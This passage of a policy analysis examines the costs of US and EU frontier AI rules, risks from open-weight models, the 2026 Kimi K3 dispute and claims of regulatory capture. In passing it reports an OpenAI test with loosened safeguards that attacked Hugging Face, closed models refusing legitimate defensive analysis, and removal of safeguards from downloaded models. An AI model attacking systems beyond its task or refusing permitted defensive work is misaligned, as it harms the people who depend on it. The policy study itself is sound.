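The financial thresholds in these laws assume that a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford an audit and a much smaller one can't. That is probably right. Estimates suggest that even the strictest US proposal would add only a few million dollars a year to a careful large developer's costs, not counting the cost of any delay. But most of that cost would be no lower for a small firm, so it could ruin one that had to pay it.

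### What each part costs

Brundage and colleagues give loose price estimates for outside audits, "with very high uncertainty":

- $300,000 to $600,000 for a review of a few weeks to a few months, in which the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements;
- $1 million or more for a review of several months, in which the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence;
- several million dollars a year for continuous access and specialised technical checks.

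Based on these figures, the Massachusetts proposal would cost Larkspur roughly $3.5 million to $4.5 million a year, assuming $1 million for each of three or four evaluations and $500,000 for the compliance audit. The Illinois audit alone might cost about $500,000.

A review can be cheap because it covers very little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that three researchers took six days to carry out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues also ran simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing. More data and computing helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false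 answer. So a developer that refuses access can sometimes, but not always, make up for it by paying for more testing.

Running a standard test is cheap. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific work on natural hazards, one full run cost $3,272 for Claude Fable 5 and $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *SecProbe* (2026) gives a budget of about $5,000 for nine models to attempt 353 cybersecurity tasks with each of two agent programs, or roughly 80 cents per attempt. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that costs multiply when developers rerun tests after every change, and that a single pass over one benchmark can cost more than $2,200. At that price, a hundred passes would cost $220,000. Staff cost far more. Fifty researchers at an illustrative $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $20 million a year.

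In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. It expected this paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total and counted at most 15 companies above the thresholds. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, works this out to 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that a California impact assessment used for lawyers, that is about $33,500 a year.

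Industry groups said the estimate was much too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, whose estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. None of these numbers is reliable, including the official one. A 2018 government review that Rinehart cites found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But even $815,500 is less than 0.2% of $500 million in revenue.

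Some figures for Europe look much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add as much as 17% to development costs. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17% to a 2021 study, done before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models, so the figure doesn't include the cost of those duties. Legislative fiscal analyses deal mainly with public spending rather than companies' costs. The analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature, for example, considers the Labor Commissioner's costs of enforcing the whistleblower rules.

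These estimates leave out security and delay, either of which could cost more than the evaluations. The cost of protecting model weights depends on whether a company is defending against a curious employee or a foreign intelligence service. If Larkspur 5 would bring in an extra $400 million a year, each month of delay would cost about $33 million in sales, several times as much as a year of outside evaluations. A law that makes developers wait for approval could therefore cost them far more than one that requires the same evaluations but lets them release in the meantime, as the Massachusetts proposal would.

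### What a careful developer would pay anyway

A company that already tests its models shouldn't count all of its testing as a cost of the law. The figures below are invented, but they illustrate how far total testing costs can exceed the costs the law adds at a careful company like Larkspur.

| Yearly cost | Total | Without the law | Added by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing staff and computing | $20m | $19m | $1m |
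| Security | $30m | $29.5m | $0.5m |
| Outside evaluations and audit | $3.5m | $1m | $2.5m |
| Legal work and reporting | $1.5m | $0.5m | $1m |
| Total | $55m | $50m | $5m |

The law is responsible for only $5 million of the careful company's $55 million in spending. It might add $50 million for a careless rival that spends only $5 million on the same work, but most of that would pay for precautions the rival should already have taken. The law could also cost careful companies more than they expect. METR, for example, doesn't charge Anthropic for its reviews, but a legal duty to hire evaluators several times a year would probably end such arrangements.

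### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

An evaluator needs about as long to study whether a model can help make a pathogen if its developer has 50 employees as if it has 5,000. If compliance costs a fixed amount F plus a proportion v of a company's budget B, then its share of the budget is

F/B + v

As the budget grows, F/B shrinks towards zero. The illustration below assumes a fixed cost of $5 million a year and nothing else.

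| Yearly budget | Share spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% |

Small firms may also pay more for the same work. Rinehart gives an example from California's privacy rules, where officials assumed a company's own staff would spend 120 hours on a risk assessment at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. A firm without suitable staff could pay a consultant $148 an hour, or $17,760 for the same hours.

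However, a company with a $20 million budget couldn't train a model above 10^26 FLOP, since renting the chips would cost about $140 million. The 25% figure shows what could happen if legislators removed the thresholds, not what they have proposed. The smallest company that would count as large under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, and a $500,000 audit would add 0.15% to that. For Juniper, the open-weight start-up in the previous section, the same audit would cost 2.5% of its average yearly revenue of $20 million, which is noticeable but affordable for a company with $1.5 billion from investors.

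The share would be higher in Europe, where about $14 million in chip rental is enough to cross the threshold. An outside evaluation costing between $300,000 and $1 million would add 2% to 7% to that cost. The burden could also grow in the United States if training gets cheaper and evaluation doesn't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites Epoch AI's estimates that training cost $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. A $600,000 audit would have added 29% to the first and 1.5% to the second.

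### Audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The closest precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It requires the managers of every public company to assess the controls that keep its accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Larger companies must also hire an outside auditor to check that assessment, while many smaller and younger ones are exempt.

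RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces figures that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published in 2006. They show that the larger a company's market value, the smaller the share of its revenue it spent on audit fees.

| Market value | Median audit fees as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 1.14% |
| $75–250 million | 0.56% |
| $250–500 million | 0.40% |
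| $500–700 million | 0.30% |
| $700 million–$1 billion | 0.25% |
| More than $1 billion | 0.13% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest companies therefore paid almost nine times as much as the largest. These figures are total audit fees, and small companies would have paid proportionally more for an ordinary audit too, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap the act caused.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect by tracking companies that lost their exemption. In a sample of 98 from 2019 to 2023, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid for early checks. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies.

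Audit fees also leave out staff time. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that Representative Ann Wagner has said the requirement can cost a small company more than $1 million a year. Internal costs rise little with company size in a survey that GAO cites, averaging $1 million to $1.3 million for companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue and about $1.8 million for those with more.

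Audits can also get more expensive over time. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. Officials said the auditing standard had not changed since 2007. AI evaluators will probably also add tests as they discover new dangers, so early prices may understate later ones.

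The exemption saved small companies money, but it may have made their accounts less reliable. In 2023, exempt companies issued 62% of corrections to published accounts, although they make up only about half of public companies. They might have made more mistakes than other companies even with an audit, because they tend to be younger and have weaker controls. Audits also miss many problems, and one study that GAO cites found that auditors had warned only 34% of companies with unreliable accounts about their controls before the companies corrected the accounts. Whitehouse (2017) reported on a study of the exemption's costs and benefits, which suggested that it left investors no better off.

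### Europe's data protection rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, applies to companies of any size that process the personal data of people in the EU. Its effects therefore give some idea of what happens when a law covers small firms as well as large ones.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded each site's vendors. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of this increase, although AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like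 GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* reports that both lost business in absolute terms.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The timing is convincing evidence that the deadline caused the initial drop, since three quarters of it happened within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some site owners may have stopped worrying about enforcement.

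In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so the loss wasn't limited to apps that nobody wanted. In a separate survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

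The main weakness of the app study is that the GDPR applied to developers around the world, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. Anything else that changed in the Play Store at about the same time could explain part of the fall. Besides adding paperwork, the GDPR limited how apps could use personal data for advertising, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. An AI safety audit wouldn't restrict a company's main source of income in this way.

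Both GDPR studies are good reasons not to apply expensive AI rules to everyone. They are much less useful for estimating the direct cost of rules that exempt small firms, and Sarbanes-Oxley is a better guide to that. But the vendor study shows how small firms can suffer because of their customers' decisions, and an exemption may not prevent that.

### Costs that reach exempt firms

Exempt firms may still have to pay a lawyer to find out that they are exempt. The FRONTIER Act's unclear definition could worry a three-person team that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. A $30,000 legal opinion would be trivial for Larkspur but would take 10% of a small team's $300,000 budget.

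Investors may also be more cautious. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the GDPR coincided with lower venture capital investment in European technology firms, though this doesn't prove that the GDPR caused the fall. Policy staff at a16z say people often reassure them that a rule will cover only three to seven companies. They reply that they want many companies to compete at the frontier, and that their funds last ten years. An investor with that horizon has reason to care about the rules a start-up will face once it succeeds.

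But audit fees alone shouldn't discourage many investors. Suppose Juniper has a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. If success brought compliance costs of $5 million a year, and investors valued those costs at 20 times that amount, the successful company would be worth $100 million less. Its expected value today would fall by 1%, from $1 billion to $990 million. The power to block a model would probably worry investors more, because it could eliminate most of a company's revenue at once.

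Some firms might try to stay below a threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs encourage companies to look for ways around the EU AI Act while obeying its wording. Suppose a company has $490 million in revenue and keeps 20% of each extra sale as profit. Another $20 million in sales would earn it $4 million but push it past a $500 million threshold and add $5 million in costs, so it might postpone a contract until January. The added profit would exceed the new costs once revenue passed $515 million, which a fast-growing company would reach within weeks.

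Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* describes RAND research finding that higher costs under Sarbanes-Oxley led more small public companies to go private. An AI company couldn't escape the frontier laws that way, but it could stop a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below the compute threshold, then improve the model by other means. This matters more than avoidance that only changes when companies sign contracts, because it affects which models they build.

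Large companies may also pass duties on by contract. If Larkspur has 72 hours to report an incident, it may require its customers to keep detailed logs and report suspicious behaviour within 24 hours. SB 53 is aimed mainly at large developers, but the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) also discusses businesses that use AI for credit decisions, cybersecurity and fraud prevention.

Customers could put similar pressure on small developers. A bank that is used to seeing an outside evaluation from every large AI company might start asking Juniper for one. Juniper would then have to spend several hundred thousand dollars or risk losing the contract, even in a state that exempts it. Similarly, websites may have preferred large vendors after the GDPR because they seemed legally safer. If the bank has good reason to want the evidence, though, the money would also buy something useful.

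### What start-up groups claim

American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* calls the mixture of state rules "a complete barrier to entry for startups". The group's partners include Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. The statement gives no cost figures. Its claim covers all state AI regulation, and many laws without size thresholds could together be a serious problem for a start-up. But the claim is wrong about the state laws on catastrophic risk, which don't apply to most start-ups.

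Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that the Commerce Department's compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. The department had a convincing answer at the time, having concluded in its own analysis that every company above the thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company and that the rule would have no significant effect on small companies.

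Andreessen Horowitz's staff are more persuasive when they say that many start-ups have no general counsel or head of policy. Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley and the GDPR supports their view that such firms struggle with rules written for large companies. For the US proposals, this is a good argument for keeping the money tests and writing clear definitions, but a poor one against requiring Larkspur or Anthropic to pay for an evaluation. It is a stronger argument against Europe's duties for models with systemic risk, which apply regardless of a developer's revenue.

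## Can developers of open-weight models meet the same safety rules?

Larkspur could pay for an evaluation more easily than Juniper, but money wouldn't help either of them control a model after publishing its weights. Some safety duties depend on that control, so they can be impossible for both Amazon and a volunteer team to meet, even if the law doesn't mention open models.

### What changes when the weights are public

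If Larkspur plans to put the weights of Larkspur 5 online, it can first test the model, hire an evaluator and publish a system card, just as it would for a closed model. Outsiders can check its results more easily after the release because they don't need permission to test the model. But people who run a downloaded model can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes, so the tests have to show what the model can do without those safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that a worst-case assessment must cover malicious fine-tuning.

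After the release, Larkspur can monitor requests on its own servers but not on anyone else's. Companies that host open models for customers could do some of the monitoring. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would need about 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has, so most people will probably use a hosted copy. A determined attacker can still rent machines and run a private copy.

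Updating safeguards is harder too. If a tester gets past a closed model's biology filter, Larkspur can fix the filter for every customer the next day. With open weights, it can only publish a corrected version. This works well for open-source software because people with vulnerable computers want the fix, but someone misusing a model has no reason to install it.

Larkspur can still report the incidents it knows about. New York's 72-hour deadline starts only when a developer learns facts that suggest an incident, so an open developer can obey the law while knowing and reporting much less than a closed one.

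Larkspur can restrict access by writing a licence that forbids dangerous uses, and honest companies will follow it. It can also let vetted organisations use a hosted version for a few months before it publishes the weights, but after that it can't ban anyone.

The clearest difference is that developers of open-weight models can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, Anthropic could only have taken down its own copies. The European Commission's power to recall a model and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same limit.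 A law should therefore limit the duty to withdraw a model to copies that the developer controls, as California's legislators eventually did in SB 1047.

A rule that applies equally to open and closed developers can still restrict open release more. If a law required every developer to be able to cut off a dangerous user within 24 hours, no open developer could comply, however rich, so the law would ban open release of even harmless models. A law against releasing any model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe would also be stricter for open developers, because they couldn't count filters or account bans as protection. But they could still release models that weren't capable enough to be dangerous, and the extra strictness would reflect a difference in risk.

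The US proposals mostly resemble the second rule. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, the question is whether a developer's models pose a significant risk as deployed. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat more favorable to open release because it balances a model's benefits against its risks, and the benefits may be larger when anyone can adapt the model.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

This problem became a public dispute in July 2026. On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

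The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. There were also reports that officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open models.

Nearly 200 start-ups asked the Trump administration for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Signatories to the letters, which came from a new group called the Little Tech Association, included Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, The Next Web reported. They argued that a ban would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents" and act as a tax, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reported that one member, Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle, predicted hundreds of companies would collapse immediately. That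 is probably an exaggeration, since many could switch to American open models or pay more for closed ones, but the extra cost could still put some out of business.

Larger companies then joined in with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July whose 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

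Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that want cheap models. Meta, Mistral and Arcee AI publish open weights. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 organisations, including cloud companies such as CoreWeave that rent out machines for running models. It also lists non-profits with less to gain, such as EleutherAI.

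Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend. Their interests are less obvious because both mostly sell closed models, though they release some open ones. OpenAI had also been warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of protecting its business. On 27 July, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposed three measures instead:

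- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- compulsory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The two sides disagree less than their argument suggested. The letter doesn't reject compulsory testing, and Amodei doesn't want to ban open models as a category. Neither addresses the harder question of what should happen when an open model fails a test that an equally capable closed model would pass because of its safeguards. If the government could block the release, compulsory testing might amount to a ban on open weights at the frontier, at least until developers find safeguards that last. Critics are right to worry about this, but such a ban would result from the tests rather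 than from a general rule against openness.

### What people gain from open weights

Researchers can examine and change the internal workings of an open model, which companies rarely let outsiders do with a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute relies on weights for some of its own safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

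Open models also let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses both open and closed models, cites classified or legally privileged documents and work that needs an audit trail for a court. The firm finds that closed models are often better for general analysis and drafting.

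Open models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones, for attackers as well as legitimate users. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running an open model depends on the hardware.

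Customers of an open model also don't have to worry that its developer will withdraw it. Developers who had built on Fable 5 before the June shutdown told The Information that it had hurt them, and interest in open models grew.

The effect on competition is harder to measure. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build applications on Chinese models. That seems very high if it means all start-ups, but the letter also gives firmer examples, such as Airbnb's chatbot, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Open models give companies an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban would remove some of the best alternatives, whereas a testing rule would remove only those that failed the tests.

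### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that closed American models refused to analyse the attacker's code when Hugging Face investigated, so the company used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI had reduced its own models' safeguards for the test that led to the attack, so Hugging Face had less access to capable tools than its attacker did.

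Amodei doubts that broad access will always favour defenders. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

The risk from an open model depends heavily on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose a new open model lets both attackers and defenders find the same software flaw on the day of its release. Attackers can exploit the flaw until each organization installs a fix, which might take a bank three days and a hospital 90. But if the software's maker gets a closed version of the model four months earlier and issues the fix at once, both can install it before attackers have the model. UK AISI found a similar delay between closed and open models, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailing the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

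Developers could therefore keep much of the cybersecurity benefit of open weights by giving defenders early access and publishing the weights later. Anthropic already gives selected organisations early access to its cyber models through Project Glasswing. But a company then chooses who counts as a defender. A hospital or a small open-source project might never be selected, and Hugging Face needed help before it could have applied for access.

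The Hugging Face case is a good argument for keeping moderately capable open models available and for giving defenders closed models that don't refuse legitimate work. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models, since GLM-5.2 was sufficient despite being well behind the frontier. Amodei's concern is more convincing for biology, although nobody has tested it, or should test it, on a real attack.

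### Measuring marginal risk

The fairest way to judge a release is to compare the risk with it to the risk without it. In the earlier formula for biological risk, A × b × (s₁ − s₀), 50 people tried each year (A), 10% of them got past the safeguards (b), and the closed model added a yearly risk of about 1 in 220. If the developer published the weights, b would be close to 100% and the added risk would rise to about 1 in 22 a year, with no change in the model's abilities.

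The answer also depends on s₀, attackers' chance of success without the model, which should reflect the best tools they can already get. If another company had published an equally capable model last month, s₀ would equal s₁, the chance with the model, and the new release would not raise attackers' chance of success.

But comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose nine open models released in turn each raise the chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Each release adds a yearly risk of 0.005, or 1 in 200, which its developer might call tolerable. Together they add 0.045, as much as the single dangerous release. Evaluators should therefore also compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with textbooks and a search engine. A regulator can use the comparison with the previous model to judge what it would gain by blocking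 one release, while a government can use the fixed baseline to judge how much danger it must prepare for. The FRONTIER Act partly takes the fixed-baseline approach, since it doesn't let a developer excuse dangerous advice by pointing to another company's model.

K3's hacking ability looks different depending on the comparison. British and American government testers measured it in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They turned off the US models' safeguards to compare what the models could do at their best. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a mock company network, the results were:

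| Model | Average step reached |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (already downloadable) | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Best US closed models | 28.5 |

K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses, while the best US models did so on about half of the tasks.

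The relevant measure of K3's added hacking risk is its improvement over GLM-5.2, from step 11 to step 17, because GLM-5.2 could already do much of what K3 can. This increase is noticeable but leaves K3 well short of the frontier. Closed models are better at hacking, but that doesn't make K3 safe, because criminals can't normally use closed models without safeguards. The testers also found that K3's own safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks. This comparison covers only hacking, not what K3 adds to biological risk.

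A full estimate would also subtract the harm the release prevents, such as attacks that fail because defenders used the model to fix a flaw first. It should leave a margin for error, because an open developer, unlike a closed one, can't add safeguards later if it underestimates a risk.

### Building safety into the weights

Open developers would find it easier to meet the same safety rules if they could publish a model that lacked dangerous knowledge in the first place. In the most thorough early test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. In one version they removed all flagged documents, and in another they used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the later part of training. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

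The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the targeted biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added only after training. It took less than 1% of the training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this amount of fine-tuning is not very expensive, but they think getting good data would be the bigger obstacle, since a fairly harmless set of biology documents and test questions had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody has directly tested whether a model without background knowledge would use such information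 less well on complex real tasks. Human novices usually search less effectively than experts, so filtering may still help.

Two later studies tested how well the protection withstands fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed knowledge during training as well as filtering the data. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The study used medical papers as a stand-in for dangerous material, so it did not test the method on weapons knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost ability, although larger models needed more computing to recover it.

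Amodei's reply mentions another approach, modular training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic. They added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Training on a virology paper always changed the virology module but only sometimes changed the shared core. The developer could then delete that module to remove most of the specialised knowledge.

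This could suit open release well. Larkspur could train one model, keep the full version on its servers for vetted laboratories, and publish a version without the virology module. In the researchers' example with five versions, training a separate filtered model for each would have taken five times as much computing.

The method also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the model with its modules deleted predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had used 60% of the training compute. For filtering, the figure was 85%, because the unlabelled documents stayed in the training data. Even at 60%, the model was far from ignorant of the removed subjects, though some of its ability to predict the text was general skill with language. The effect was stronger in larger models, but the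 largest had only 5 billion parameters. The researchers tested only a small amount of fine-tuning, and didn't test how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

Biology is the most promising use for these methods, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens without making the model much worse at most jobs. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, since finding a security flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing a bug. Filtering seems to work for specific facts but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text weren't reliably harder to misuse, so filtering probably won't prevent loss of control either.

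These methods are worth encouraging, but they don't prove that a model is safe. An evaluator could give a team a fixed budget to restore the missing knowledge, let it use search tools, and test the result. The developer would have to arrange this test before release and plan for it before training, because it can't filter the training data afterwards.

### When the leading open models are Chinese

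Moonshot and Zhipu could publish weights in China even if their models failed an American test. A US law could apply when they sell access to American customers, but a state attorney general would probably struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring both Chinese and American models to pass safety tests before entering the US market. This could work for cloud companies and large customers such as Airbnb. It would protect them from models that are dangerous in ordinary use, such as an agent that escapes its user's control, and it would treat American developers fairly. But it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a model that failed the tests.

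The government has chosen narrower measures so far. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported no general ban as of mid-October. An order published that month required 102 federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' applications built on them, over concern that sensitive data could reach China. There was no public sign that the agencies had been using DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The order does little about catastrophic risk, and a copy of a DeepSeek model running on an agency's own isolated machines wouldn't send data to China.

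Controls on chips and distillation seem to have a larger effect on what Chinese developers can build. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. It also reported that American companies' defences against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. But Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that week, so these measures have slowed Chinese developers but have not stopped them.

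American testing rules would still cover Amazon, Nvidia and other US companies that publish weights. Defenders would also learn from tests of closed models about abilities that may reach open models within months. Governments can test Chinese open models without the developers' help, since anyone can download the weights.

Blocking an American open model would prevent little harm if an equally dangerous Chinese one were already available, and it would push American companies towards the Chinese model. Blocking makes more sense if the American model would be the first downloadable model with a serious new ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Even then, it would only delay the danger until a foreign developer caught up. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because a pandemic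 would threaten it too.

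## Is Anthropic's advocacy a case of regulatory capture?

Anthropic wants laws that would bind its competitors as well as itself, including a testing rule that open-weight developers would find harder to satisfy. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic's support for state laws that exempt small firms is poor evidence of capture. A draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 is much better evidence, although it would have done more to protect large developers from the government than to keep new competitors out.

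### What a self-interested company would ask for

The classic theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* notes that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, although economists now closely associate the article with the idea. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and benefits from it, because a government can do things a company can't, such as forbidding new competitors or restricting substitutes.

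Companies win these contests because each has more at stake than any one customer. If a rule raises prices by $1 billion a year for 100 million customers, each loses $10 and few will bother to complain. If five companies share the gain, each gets $200 million and can afford lobbyists. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise more easily than large ones. On Stigler's theory, a self-interested Anthropic would join the other large developers in seeking rules that limit entry, such as a licence only established companies could get, or that restrict substitutes, such as open-weight models.

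Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a single company can profit from a cost that it also has to pay. The company gains if the rule lets it raise its price by more than the rule adds to its own cost per sale. Larkspur, for example, earns $2 billion a year, which could be 100 million monthly subscriptions at $20. Juniper, the open-weight start-up, earns $20 million, or one million subscriptions. If a rule costs each company $5 million a year, that comes to 5 cents per subscription for Larkspur and $5 for Juniper. Juniper has to charge much more or leave the market. If this lets Larkspur charge 25 cents more without losing customers, Larkspur gains

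100 million × ($0.25 − $0.05) = $20 million a year

Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that this strategy is more credible than selling at a loss to bankrupt a rival, because it can pay off quickly and works even if the rival stays in business. The strategy fails if the law exempts Juniper, since Larkspur then pays $5 million and gets nothing. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would therefore ask for expensive rules with few exemptions, preferably ones it already follows.

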